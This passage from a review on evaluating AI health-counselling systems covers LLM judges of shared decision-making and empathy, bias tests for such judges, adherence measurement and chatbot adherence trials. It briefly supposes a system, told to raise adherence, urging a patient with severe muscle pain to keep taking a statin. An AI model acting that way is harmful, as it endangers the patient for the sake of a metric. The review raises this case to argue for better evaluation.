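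A newer model, GPT-5, did better on simpler material. In *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making*, medical students and physicians counselled a simulated patient by text chat. GPT-5 and one human expert independently scored 61 of the chats on OPTION-12, with GPT-5 scoring from the patient's point of view. Their total scores agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.86), although GPT-5 gave the higher score in 69% of the chats. The study had only one human rater, so it can't show how well two people would have agreed.

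The researchers examined the three chats with the largest disagreements. In one, GPT-5 gave the physician credit for exploring the patient's concerns when the patient had brought them up unprompted. This error could badly distort a test of counselling. If a simulated statin patient mentions a fear of muscle pain in the first message, a system that never asks about worries could still get full marks for exploring them.

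Students in this study averaged 28.4 points out of 48 and physicians 22.8, apparently as scored by GPT-5. The students may well have followed the textbook method more closely. But GPT-5 may also give more credit for textbook phrases, and the human expert's averages for each group would help show whether it does.

Hospitals may not want to send recordings of patients to an outside company, so Wit, Han and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. In *Measuring the practice of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, they report how the models scored Dutch consultations about melanoma. The best model, Gemma 3 12B, had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores. The two models designed for medicine did worse, inventing content and failing to follow instructions. Another summary of the project, *Measuring the practice and implementation of shared-decision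 making (OPTION12)*, describes 26 consultations, including 11 used for development, and gives a preliminary correlation of 0.83 for the same Gemma model. The researchers may have changed the instructions or the calculation between the two summaries, but with so few consultations neither figure is dependable. Wit and colleagues conclude that these models can't yet replace human raters.

Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting is not enough*, set a harder task. They recorded 21 consultations in which surgeons and families discussed spinal surgery for 19 children with several long-term conditions. The task was to identify which of 12 behaviours occurred in each of 7,566 short stretches of speech, rather than to give each consultation an overall score. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model working from written instructions alone, had an average kappa of 0.14 with the human labels. A small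 statistical model trained on those labels reached 0.23, and combining the two gave 0.24. The human coders' kappa with each other was 0.70, though the researchers calculated it on a slightly different basis.

Qwen was fairly good at finding talk about risks (0.40) but very poor at recognising when someone had checked the family's understanding (0.01). Modenesi and colleagues suggest that some behaviours depend on how people respond to each other, not just on the words they use. For example, "Does that make sense?" may be a real check or a habit of speech, depending on what follows. The study tested only one model with one set of instructions, so a current model might do much better.

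The researchers also found a mistake that other evaluators could easily make. Two of the children appeared in two recordings each, so labelled examples from one recording could help a model score the other. They left the affected results out of their main findings. With simulated patients, the equivalent precaution is to keep all versions of a case together, so that the statin patient doesn't appear in both the judge's examples and the test.

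In *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations*, Ponce-Ponte, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2025) measured shared decision-making indirectly, by calculating how far patients' and clinicians' ways of speaking converged in 157 consultations about blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat. Convergence was associated with higher OPTION-12 scores in two of 16 comparisons and with less decisional conflict in one other. Their significance rule allowed for about one false finding in five. These associations don't show that the measure can stand in for a human score. A patient might also start to talk like the clinician because the clinician has worn them down.

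### LLM judges of empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three communication experts, a group of online workers and three language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They rated 21 aspects of empathy, drawn from four rating schemes. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was typically 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median score. Gemini was more reliable than the online workers, but these figures don't show that it was better than an expert, because the experts' median is steadier than a single expert's score.

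Experts agreed most about visible behaviour, such as giving practical advice (0.77) or encouraging the other person to say more (0.69). They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding (0.43 on one scheme and 0.29 on another). The model also tended to agree more with the experts where they agreed more with each other. An evaluator can therefore expect more reliable scores for whether the system asked about the patient's uncle than for whether it understood the patient. The conversations weren't medical, and the people who had described their problems didn't rate the replies.

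High agreement between several LLM judges is weaker evidence, because they may share the same faults. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of judges compared emotional-support replies and gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time, counting ties. The paper cites about 63% agreement between people in earlier research. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, shows that judges can be consistent with each other without matching people. Its three judges agreed more than its three human raters did on how comprehensive an answer was (0.41 compared with 0.09 on a measure similar to kappa), yet each judge correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). This doesn't prove the judges wrong, because the people barely agreed and their average was therefore a poor standard.

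Human raters aren't always right when an automated grader disagrees with them. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) examined the 20 essays on which a model's empathy scores differed most from those of online workers. Three researchers, who didn't know which score was which, preferred the model's score by majority vote in 18 cases. This is weak evidence, because the researchers were co-authors of the study and the essays weren't counselling conversations. Still, it is a good reason to settle disagreements by rereading the conversation blind instead of assuming the person was correct.

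### Testing a judge for bias

An evaluator can test a grader for bias by changing one feature of a reply and comparing the grader's scores for the two versions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this for length, adding filler to some replies and cutting others short. Some graders preferred longer replies regardless of content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalized filler but still rewarded more complete answers. The test needs both changes because a grader that penalizes all long replies would pass a test that only added filler.

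Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may also score polite replies higher. Politeness is harder to test because a courteous phrase can be part of empathy. But thanking the statin patient for a "great question" shouldn't raise the scores for clarity, practicality or shared decision-making.

Judges may also favour replies written in their own style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines this self-preference in medical evaluation by comparing how a model's own judge and outside judges rank the same fixed answer. It reports that the bias occurs there too, and cites earlier work in which it persisted even when judges used strict yes-or-no criteria. Hiding the model's name may not prevent this bias if the judge responds to the style.

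PatientAgentBench's two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are also its two highest-ranked models, so each supplied half of its own score. They may simply be the best models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same two companies and ranked much lower, so the judges don't favour everything from their own developer. But the top two models were only 0.03 points apart. If Claude Opus 4.8 overrated itself by 0.1 points and GPT-5.5 didn't, Claude Opus 4.8's average would rise by 0.05, enough to change the order. Vatanparvar and colleagues tried larger panels, but weaker judges agreed less with clinicians. Rescoring a sample with a strong judge from a third company would be a useful check.

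For the statin patient, the tests could look like this:

| Possible bias | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Favours length | Repeat points the system has already made | No score rises |
| Dislikes length | Cut the explanation of muscle pain | The score for information falls |
| Favours politeness | Add thanks and compliments to the same advice | Scores for clarity, practicality and shared decision-making stay the same |
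| Favours its own style | Have another model reword the reply | All scores stay about the same |
| Credits the system for the patient's words | Have the patient volunteer a worry that the system had asked about | The score for asking falls |

Someone has to read the altered replies to check that nothing else changed, since rewording can remove a warning or make an explanation clearer. The evaluator should also average the change in score over many replies, because a judge's scores for the same reply may vary slightly. If the judge compares two replies side by side, the evaluator should swap their order too.

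### What agreement with clinicians leaves open

Even if a judge passes all these tests and gives exactly the same scores as a panel of clinicians (a kappa of 1), its scores are only as good a guide to patients' benefit as the clinicians' scores. If the clinicians reward any reply that steers the statin patient towards the tablet, or don't notice that nobody told the patient about the option of declining, the judge's scores will contain the same errors.

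Choosing different raters doesn't solve this, because observers and patients often disagree about the same consultation, and a grader that copies one group's ratings will miss whatever that group misses. To learn whether a high score predicts any benefit, the evaluator has to follow patients after the conversation and compare the scores with what patients understood, whether they took the medicine they agreed to, and how their health changed.

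## Measuring adherence

A transcript cannot show whether the statin patient later takes the tablet. Despite its name, MedConsultBench's Adherence-Oriented Counseling score rates only what the system writes. To measure adherence, an evaluator has to decide which patient behaviour to count, then follow patients for months after the conversation.

### Starting, taking and continuing

In 2012, Vrijens and colleagues published a taxonomy of adherence from a European research project called ABC. As *Persistence as a Robust Indicator of Medication Adherence-Related Quality and Performance* explains, it has three parts:

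- initiation: the patient takes the first dose
- implementation: how closely the patient's doses match the plan, from the first dose to the last
- discontinuation: the patient stops taking the medicine.

Persistence is the length of time between the first dose and the last.

Suppose 100 people agree to take a statin after talking to a conversational AI. Twenty never start, and another 20 stop within a year. The remaining 60 take nine tablets out of ten. A developer who looked only at those 60 could report 90% adherence, although the other 40 aren't taking the statin. A better reminder might recover some of the missed tablets, but it wouldn't help the 20 who never started.

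*Long-term patterns of adherence to medication therapy among patients*, a Danish study of people with type 2 diabetes, found that failure to start medication contributed more to overall non-adherence than missed doses or early stopping. A trial that recruits only people who already have the medicine can't detect this failure.

### What each measure records

Every practical measure of adherence observes something close to swallowing the medicine, and each can mislead in its own way.

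| Measure | What it records | How it could mislead about the statin patient |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The patient's own account | They forget missed doses or don't want to disappoint anyone |
| Tablet count | Tablets missing from the pack | They throw some away before the appointment |
| Pharmacy refills | Medicine collected | The packs stay in a drawer |
| Electronic cap | Each time the bottle opens | They take out a week's tablets at once, or open it and take none |
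| Drug level in the blood | Medicine in the body | They take it only in the days before the test |

Some questionnaires don't ask about behaviour. *Effectiveness of a Multifaceted Mobile Health Intervention (Multi-Aid-Package) in Medication Adherence* (Arshed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2024), a trial among people with high blood pressure in Pakistan, used a 13-item scale of how confident patients were that they could take their medicines correctly, but a confident patient can still stop taking them. For the trial's other measure, a "pill count", staff asked patients how many tablets they had taken and how many they had forgotten, rather than counting the tablets themselves.

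Studies of refills usually report the proportion of days covered:

proportion of days covered = days for which the patient had medicine ÷ days in the period

If the statin patient collects five packs of 30 tablets over 180 days, the result is 150 ÷ 180 = 0.83. Researchers usually count 0.80 or more as adherent, so the patient would be classed as adherent even if they took none of the tablets. The figure also doesn't show the pattern of use. A patient who runs out for a few days every month and a patient who stops for good on day 150 can both score 0.83, although only the first is still being treated.

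Refill records can also make patients look less adherent than they are. If a doctor stops a statin because of muscle pain, every later day looks like a missed one. In *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, a report on the large American trial Nudge, Ho, Glorioso and colleagues (2025) accounted for cancelled prescriptions and for days in hospital, when the hospital would have supplied the medicine.

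Tablet counts and blood tests can give very different impressions of the same patients' adherence. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce the Risk of Nonadherence*, a 2017 trial by Labovitz and colleagues, followed 28 people who were taking blood thinners after a stroke. About half used an app that visually confirmed they had swallowed each dose. According to *Smartphone Apps for Managing Antithrombotic Therapy*, tablet counts put average adherence at 97% with the app and 91% without it. But blood tests classed all 15 app users as adherent, compared with 6 of the 12 other patients tested. The groups were tiny, and the average share of tablets taken isn't directly comparable with the share of patients classed as adherent. Still, an evaluator who had only counted tablets would have thought the comparison group was doing well.

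It makes sense to combine measures that fail in different ways, such as pharmacy refill records for everyone and blood tests for a random sample. Both groups in a trial need the same measures, because people who know that an electronic bottle cap is recording each opening may take their tablets more regularly.

### Recording an informed refusal

An informed refusal isn't non-adherence, so an evaluator should record it as a separate outcome, along with the date, what the patient understood about the benefits and harms, and when to raise the subject again.

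If the patient accepts the statin a year later, adherence measurement starts then. If a patient taking the statin makes an informed decision to stop, the plan ends on that date, and later days don't count as missed.

Suppose each of two systems discusses a statin with 200 people:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined with adequate understanding | 60 | 10 |
| Declined because of a mistaken belief | 20 | 10 |
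| Accepted | 120 | 180 |
| Accepted, and taking the tablet after six months | 84 | 108 |
| Taking the tablet, with adequate understanding | 80 | 70 |

System B has more people taking the tablet (54% of everyone, compared with 42%), while System A has better adherence among those who accepted it (70% compared with 60%). Counting everyone treats System A's 60 informed refusals as failures. An evaluator could count only those who accepted, but this compares different kinds of people, because each system influenced who said yes. Assigning people to the systems at random doesn't fix this problem.

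One solution is to keep everyone in the calculation and count the informed decisions that people carried out:

(informed refusals + informed patients taking the tablet) ÷ everyone offered it

System A scores (60 + 80) ÷ 200 = 70%, and System B scores (10 + 70) ÷ 200 = 40%. The evaluator should still publish the whole table, because two systems could get the same score with very different numbers of people taking the tablet, and a health service would want to know that.

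### A voice agent for insulin

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a conversational agent that helped people with type 2 diabetes adjust their daily insulin at home. Each day, patients told an Amazon smart speaker their blood sugar and whether they had taken their insulin, and the agent told them what dose to take. The agent was scripted and used fixed rules to set doses. The patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target and the instructions for changing the dose.

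The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to the agent or to usual care for eight weeks. Patients in usual care kept an online log and received a smart speaker that only reminded them to fill in the log.

| | Voice agent | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Average insulin adherence | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Reached the blood sugar target | 81% | 25% |
| Average change in fasting blood sugar | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
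| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |

The adherence figures come from the patients' logs, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that a blank day could mean a missed injection or just a missed entry. The difference between the groups could come entirely from record keeping. Patients with the agent logged data on 89% of days and, if blank days counted as missed, reported taking insulin on about 93% of the days they logged (82.9 ÷ 89.3). If the usual-care patients injected just as reliably but filled in the log on only 54% of days, their recorded adherence would be 0.54 × 0.93, or 50%, which is the published result.

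The blood sugar results are better evidence that the agent helped, though patients reported most of those readings themselves. They don't show whether the agent improved adherence, because it also adjusted the dose far more often. A better dose would improve blood sugar even if both groups injected equally often.

This trial shows why the system under test shouldn't also collect the adherence data. Talking to the agent filled in the log, so patients who liked using it would look more adherent even if they weren't. Insulin refills would have been a measure that didn't depend on the agent.

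### Six trials of "AI chatbots"

*Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence among patients* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials that compared a program with usual care in people with long-term illnesses.

| Condition and country | What patients received | Patients and length | Adherence measure | With program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
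| Stroke, US | Visual checks that they swallowed each dose | 28, 12 weeks | Tablet count | 97% | 91% |
| Statin treatment, US | Personalised prompts, weekly to monthly | 182, 12 months | Days covered | 74% | 64% |
| Cancer, India | Reminders and education in an app | 262, 6 months (reminders for 3) | Questionnaire score | 4.95 | 3.59 |
| High blood pressure, Pakistan | Reminders, animations and a doctor on call | 439, 6 months | Patients' own count | 38% adherent | 1% adherent |
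| Type 2 diabetes, Spain | Weekly lessons and messages | 85, 6 months | Questionnaire | 72% adherent | 52% adherent |
| Heart and circulation conditions, US | Texts and a scripted chatbot | 4,640, 12 months | Days covered | 63% | 61% |

The term "AI chatbot" covers very different things here. In the Pakistani trial, a doctor answered patients' questions, and an IT specialist and two research assistants oversaw the messages. The stroke app was mainly used to watch people take their medicine. The last row is part of the Nudge trial, whose protocol, *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence*, described a planned "artificial intelligent interactive chat bot". The published results call it a "fixed-message chatbot". Chen and colleagues write that most of the programs seemed to follow rules or predefined steps, and they don't describe any as using a large language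 model. Their review is therefore mostly about reminders and scripted support, not generative counselling.

To combine such different measures, Chen and colleagues converted each result to a standardised difference, as Howcroft and colleagues did for empathy. The average across the six trials was 0.69. If adherence follows a bell curve, the average patient with a program would do better than about 75% of patients without one.

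The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 1.22, so the trials are compatible with an average effect anywhere from very small to very large. I², which was 97%, is the share of the variation between trials that chance can't explain:

I² = 1 − (variation expected by chance ÷ observed variation)

At 97%, the results vary about 33 times as much as they would by chance alone, so the average of 0.69 is a poor prediction of what any particular program would achieve.

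Standardising also distorts the comparison. In the statin trial, days covered rose by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 34 points, so the standardised difference is 10 ÷ 34, or 0.30. Tablet counts in the stroke trial rose by less than 7 points, but they varied so little between patients that the standardised difference is 1.26, four times as large.

The results also depended strongly on how researchers measured adherence:

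| Measure | Trials | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 3 | 1.14 | 0.52 to 1.75 |
| Pill counts | 2 | 1.05 | 0.86 to 1.25 |
| Proportion of days covered | 2 | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.37 |

The Pakistani trial appears in two rows because it used both a questionnaire and patients' own counts. Patients in these trials knew whether they had the program, and those who had received months of friendly reminders may have felt they ought to report taking their tablets. Pharmacy records don't depend on what patients report, and they showed little or no benefit. The trials that lasted six months or more also showed no clear effect when combined (0.45, with an interval from −0.10 to 1.00). But both trials that used pharmacy records lasted a year, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit fades or was partly an effect of the questionnaires.

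Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots significantly improve adherence, but they call the evidence preliminary. Their caution seems better supported than their conclusion, because 82% of the patients came from one trial, Nudge, in which the standardised difference was 0.05.

### Adherence and health in these trials

Nudge deserves more attention than its place in that average suggests. Ho and colleagues randomised 9,501 people at three American health systems who were at least a week late in collecting a medicine for their heart, blood pressure, cholesterol or diabetes. Over the next year, the average proportion of days covered was:

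- 60.6% with usual care
- 62.0% with a plain text reminder
- 62.3% with "behavioural nudges", reminders that used findings from psychology
- 63.0% with nudges and the chatbot, which asked about common obstacles.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the chatbot group was 2.3 points ahead of usual care, or about eight more days of medicine in a year. The p-value was 0.02, which missed the limit of about 0.017 that the researchers had set by dividing the usual 0.05 by their three comparisons. The chatbot group was only one point ahead of the group that got a plain reminder, so there is little sign that the conversation added much. Emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not differ between the groups.

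The smaller statin trial, ENCOURAGE, is the closest match to the statin patient. Its 10-point gain was significant (p = 0.042), but it had only 182 participants, and small trials can easily overestimate an effect. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* also describes TEXTMEDS, an Australian trial of personalised text messages with 1,424 patients. After a year, the messages had made no difference to adherence or to LDL cholesterol, which statins lower.

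Arshed and colleagues did find a clinical benefit. After six months, the typical systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was 155 with their package and 162 with usual care. A nurse who didn't know which group patients were in took the readings, so they are stronger evidence than the patients' own counts. But the paper also reports that the package multiplied the odds of adherence by 1.7, with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 3.8, which is impossible because a confidence interval has to contain the estimate. The Spanish trial also reported better blood sugar control. In both trials, patients received education or access to a professional as well as reminders, so better adherence may not be the only reason for the improvement.

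### Generative systems

There is much less evidence about systems that write their own replies. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, found 38 studies of such systems for diabetes, obesity, heart disease and related conditions. Half were technical evaluations, such as tests on simulated output. Few of the others measured behaviour or physical health, and those that did were mostly pilots, short studies or reports on a single person. Users generally liked the systems.

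Many of the systems were hybrids in which the language model typically explained risks and offered sympathy, while reminders and self-monitoring more often followed rules. If a hybrid improved adherence, an evaluator would need to compare it with the same system without the language model to find out whether the conversation had helped. Only 13 of the 38 studies fully reported the model's instructions, so other teams couldn't easily repeat most of the studies.

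Sun, Xu and colleagues measured adherence in a 2026 randomised trial, *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*. They assigned 180 patients at a Chinese hospital to ordinary health education, AI-assisted education in a copy of their doctor's voice, or AI-assisted education in a copy of their own voice. A month later, patients who had heard the copy of their own voice had better adherence, with a standardised difference of 0.74.

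Adherence was a secondary outcome, and one month is a very short time over which to measure it for a long-term medicine. The main outcome was "education content compliance", which ChatGPT scored straight after the lesson, so it can't measure whether patients followed their treatment. All three groups received the same content for the same length of time, so the trial tested a way of delivering information more than a conversation about a patient's doubts.

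A generative system could plausibly do better than a scripted one with the statin patient, because it can respond to whatever the patient says about their uncle's legs. This still needs to be tested. A suitable trial would randomise people newly prescribed a statin to a generative system, a scripted one or usual care, and follow their refills for at least a year.

### Why better adherence may not improve health

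Human support for adherence has a mixed record. *Ways to help people follow prescribed medicines*, a 2014 Cochrane review by Nieuwlaat and colleagues, examined 182 randomised trials that measured both adherence and a clinical outcome. Only 17 had the lowest risk of bias. Most of these tested intensive help, often from pharmacists or other professionals who provided education, counselling or daily support. Only five of the 17 improved both adherence and clinical outcomes, and the reviewers found nothing those five had in common. Even the best methods had modest effects. The search for trials ended in January 2013, so the review predates modern chatbots, but it gives a reason to doubt that a few automated messages will improve health.

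Comparisons between people who do and don't take their medicine look far more encouraging, largely because of the healthy adherer effect, which appears even with a placebo. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their placebo reliably had fewer traffic and workplace accidents. The placebo is unlikely to have prevented these accidents, but careful people may both take their tablets reliably and behave more safely.

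The best-known case is the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial in men who had survived a heart attack. Among the men on placebo, five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher for those who took their dummy tablets reliably. In a 2016 reanalysis, Murray and Hernán adjusted for differences in the men's health and habits at the start and during the trial, and the gap shrank to 2.5 points. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) used better methods and obtained estimates between −0.7 and 4.5 points. These estimates have wide intervals, but they support the view that the dummy tablets did nothing and that the original gap reflected other differences between the men.

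That analysis required 39 facts about each man at the start and check-ups every four months. A counselling app's developer will rarely know that much about its users. If the developer reports only that people who follow the app's advice are healthier, readers can't tell how much the app contributed.

The same problem affects claims about engagement. *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence*, a later analysis of Nudge, compares patients who replied to the texts with those who didn't. The researchers randomly chose who received texts, but patients decided whether to reply. Those who replied may also have been more likely to collect their prescriptions anyway, so this comparison can't establish the title's claim that engagement improves adherence.

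The way researchers summarise refills can change the conclusion. In *Does the association between adherence to statin medications and mortality depend*, people who had a statin for at least 80% of days over the whole study were no less likely to die than others (adjusted hazard ratio 0.97, where 1 means no difference). When the researchers updated each person's adherence over time, the ratio was 0.75. The updated measure uses more information, but it could exaggerate the benefit if people stop taking statins because they are dying.

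Adherence only helps when the treatment is right. In *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality*, Simpson, Eurich and colleagues (2006) found that people who reliably took drugs that turned out to be harmful had 2.9 times the odds of dying compared with people who took them less reliably, though the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.04 to 8.11). The Coronary Drug Project stopped three of its five active treatments early because of adverse events, so men who took those drugs faithfully were adhering to a treatment that was bad for them.

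A counselling system could cause the same kind of harm on a smaller scale. Suppose the statin patient develops severe muscle pain and the system, instructed to improve adherence, encourages them to keep taking the drug. Their refill record would still show excellent adherence. An evaluation should therefore include cases in which the right advice is to stop and call a doctor, and the adherence measure shouldn't penalise the system for giving that advice.

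### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose an evaluator hopes that a new system will raise the share of patients who take their statin as agreed from 50% to 60%. The usual approximate formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For this trial,

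n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 = 384.2

so each group needs 385 patients. If a fifth of them might drop out, the evaluator should recruit 385 ÷ 0.8, or 482, per group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The insulin trial had 16 patients in each group. Nayak and colleagues designed it to detect a very large effect, a rise from 40% to 84% in the share of patients with controlled blood sugar. A trial that small would usually miss a 10-point improvement.

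An evaluator can enroll fewer patients by comparing average days covered, which uses more information than a pass mark of 80%. Under a pass mark, patients at 10% and 79% both fail. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed only 476 people across four groups to detect a 10-point difference in the average. They enrolled 9,501, partly to detect smaller effects.

Measuring heart attacks and strokes directly would be far harder. On the illustrative figures, a person's ten-year risk is 10% without the tablet and 7.5% with it. A group's average risk is therefore 8.75% if 50% of its members take the tablet for the whole ten years, and 8.5% if 60% do. The trial would need nearly 200,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to detect that difference of a quarter of a percentage point.

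A more realistic trial could measure LDL cholesterol after a few months as well as refills. The main weakness of refill records is that they don't show whether patients take the pills they collect. A cholesterol test would reveal this, because LDL barely changes in patients who don't take them. LDL would also barely change in patients who made an informed refusal, so the evaluator should report the number of informed refusals next to the cholesterol results.

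## Whether better communication leads to better health

Trials that follow patients for months are slow and expensive, so the case for scoring an AI system's conversations rests mostly on research with human clinicians. If patients do better when a doctor explains, listens and shares decisions, a system that does the same might help them too. This research is extensive, but most of it compares patients who already had different doctors, or different opinions of their doctors. Far fewer studies changed how clinicians communicate and then recorded what happened to patients.

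### Communication and adherence

Zolnierek and DiMatteo combined 127 results in *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment* (2009). Of these, 106 (83%) came from studies that only measured how physicians communicated and whether their patients adhered. The other 21 came from experiments in which researchers trained physicians to communicate better.

In the larger group, the average correlation was 0.19, so communication and adherence shared about 4% of their variation. Zolnierek and DiMatteo describe this as a 19% higher risk of non-adherence among patients whose physician communicates poorly. The figure appears to come from a standard way of illustrating a correlation, which imagines that half of all patients adhere and half have a good communicator:

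adherence with a good communicator = 50% + (19% ÷ 2) = 59.5%

adherence with a poor communicator = 50% − (19% ÷ 2) = 40.5%

The gap is 19 percentage points in a hypothetical population, and it would be smaller where most people take their medicine. It also can't establish that communication caused the difference. The 21 experiments are better evidence of causation. In them, training multiplied the odds of adherence by 1.62, which by the same conversion means 56% of patients adhering instead of 44%.

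Newer trials are less encouraging. *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners’ communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 studies published from 2014 to January 2025, six of them randomised trials.

| Patients | Who communicated, and how | Number | Average adherence with the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, Turkey | Nurses, motivational interviewing | 80 | 83.0 | 68.1 |
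| Cancer, US | Hospital physicians | 44 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Diabetes, France | Pharmacists, interviews | 377 | 94.8 | 92.3 |
| Condition not reported, US | Pharmacists, phone calls | 186 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pneumonia, US | Pharmacists, motivational interviewing | 30 | 87% | 64% |
| Heart failure, US | Pharmacists, counselling at discharge | 16 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

The trials used different scales, so results can be compared only within each row. The combined standardised difference was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.93, which includes both a slight harm and a very large benefit. Much of the average comes from the Turkish trial, where the difference was about 1.8 standard deviations and patients reported their own adherence. The two largest trials measured adherence from pharmacy refills or medical records and found almost no difference. In the French trial adherence was already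 above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

Keshtkar and colleagues also pooled eight of the observational studies and found a correlation of 0.35, nearly twice the 2009 figure. They correctly conclude that communication is consistently associated with adherence. This association does not establish that improving a clinician's communication improves adherence, and they rate the certainty of the trial evidence on that question as very low.

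Some trials do point to a benefit. *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* pooled 15 trials with 4,033 patients and found that those who received extra explanation or support were 1.24 times as likely to be following their treatment a month later. However, nine of the trials had a high risk of bias, and there were signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The benefit was also clear only in trials where patients averaged over 65. An older person leaving hospital with several new medicines may not know what to take, which is a different problem from the statin patient's uncertainty about whether to take a medicine.

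### How a link can arise without an effect

The observational studies have two problems that a larger sample can't solve. One is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. *Impact of satisfaction with physician–patient communication on self-care and adherence*, a study of people with high blood pressure, cites evidence that patients who look after themselves have better conversations with their physicians as a result.

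Adherence can affect how patients rate their doctors. Suppose two people have been prescribed a statin. One takes it, comes back with lower cholesterol, and gets congratulations and a relaxed chat. The other hasn't taken it and gets a lecture. If both rate their doctor on the way out, the adherent patient will probably give the higher rating, even though the doctor's manner had no influence on whether either of them took the tablets.

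The other problem is confounding, in which a third factor affects both communication and adherence. Money could be such a factor. Suppose 200 people have a prescription, and within each group below, adherence is the same whether or not the doctor communicates well.

| | Patients | Have a doctor who communicates well | Take the tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can easily afford care | 100 | 80 | 80% |
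| Struggle to afford care | 100 | 40 | 50% |

Among the 120 people whose doctors communicate well, 64 + 20 = 84 take their tablets, or 70%. Among the other 80, 16 + 30 = 46 do, or 57.5%. A researcher who ignored income would find a gap of 12.5 percentage points, even though communication had no effect on anyone.

Researchers can adjust for factors they recorded, such as income, but not for those they never measured. Low mood, for example, could lead a patient both to rate the doctor harshly and to miss doses. *The impact of doctor–patient communication on medication adherence and blood pressure control* describes a study in which patients who were happier with their doctor's communication were more confident in managing their treatment and adhered to it better. Perhaps the doctor gave them that confidence, but confident people may also find doctors easier to talk to.

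Self-reports add to the difficulty. Eighteen of the 24 studies that Keshtkar and colleagues found asked patients about their own adherence, and patients often rated the communication too. Someone who likes to give agreeable answers will rate both highly.

### Shared decision-making and what follows it

In observational studies, shared decision-making was positively associated with 54% of the outcomes about patients' feelings and knowledge, 37% of those about behaviour and 25% of those about health. The evidence is clearest when patients themselves report that they shared in the decision, but a good mood could influence both that report and their answers about outcomes.

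Randomised trials confirm the first part of this pattern. Many of them tested decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or web pages that set out the options with their benefits and harms and help patients work out what matters to them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers 209 such trials with 107,698 participants in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). Compared with usual care:

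- patients scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge
- they were 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately
- they were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values
- they were 0.72 times as likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

If 32 in 100 people made an informed choice in line with their values under usual care, 56 would do so with a decision aid. Researchers assigned the aids at random, so these results support a causal claim. The reviewers rate the evidence as high-certainty for knowledge and moderate-certainty for informed choices that match people's values. Decision regret did not change. The reviewers say the effect on adherence still needs study.

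There is a plausible reason to expect better communication to improve health. *Creating a Conversation*, an account by the developers of a decision aid called Statin Choice, points out that patients make the final decision about a statin anyway, even if only by not collecting it or by stopping it. A conversation that brings out a patient's dislike of daily tablets might prevent a prescription they would never have used, or help them find a way to live with taking the tablets.

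A trial in Minnesota tested this with Statin Choice and a similar aid for diabetes drugs. Branda, LeBlanc and colleagues (2013), in *Shared decision making for patients with type 2 diabetes*, randomly assigned ten primary care practices to use one aid or the other, so each practice also supplied comparison patients for the aid it didn't have. In 39 recorded consultations, raters gave clinicians an average OPTION score of 50 with an aid and 28 without. Patients whose clinicians used an aid could also answer more questions about their treatment.

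But there was no clear effect on adherence or cholesterol, and the trial was so small that it had little chance of detecting one. Branda and colleagues planned to enrol 240 patients but analysed 103. Only 16 people in the statin comparison had a prescription. Of these, 4 of the 5 in the decision aid group and 7 of the 11 in the other group had tablets for at least 80% of days. LDL cholesterol fell in 5 of 19 patients with the aid and 11 of 27 without. Even if that difference were real, it could reflect informed refusals rather than a failure of the aid.

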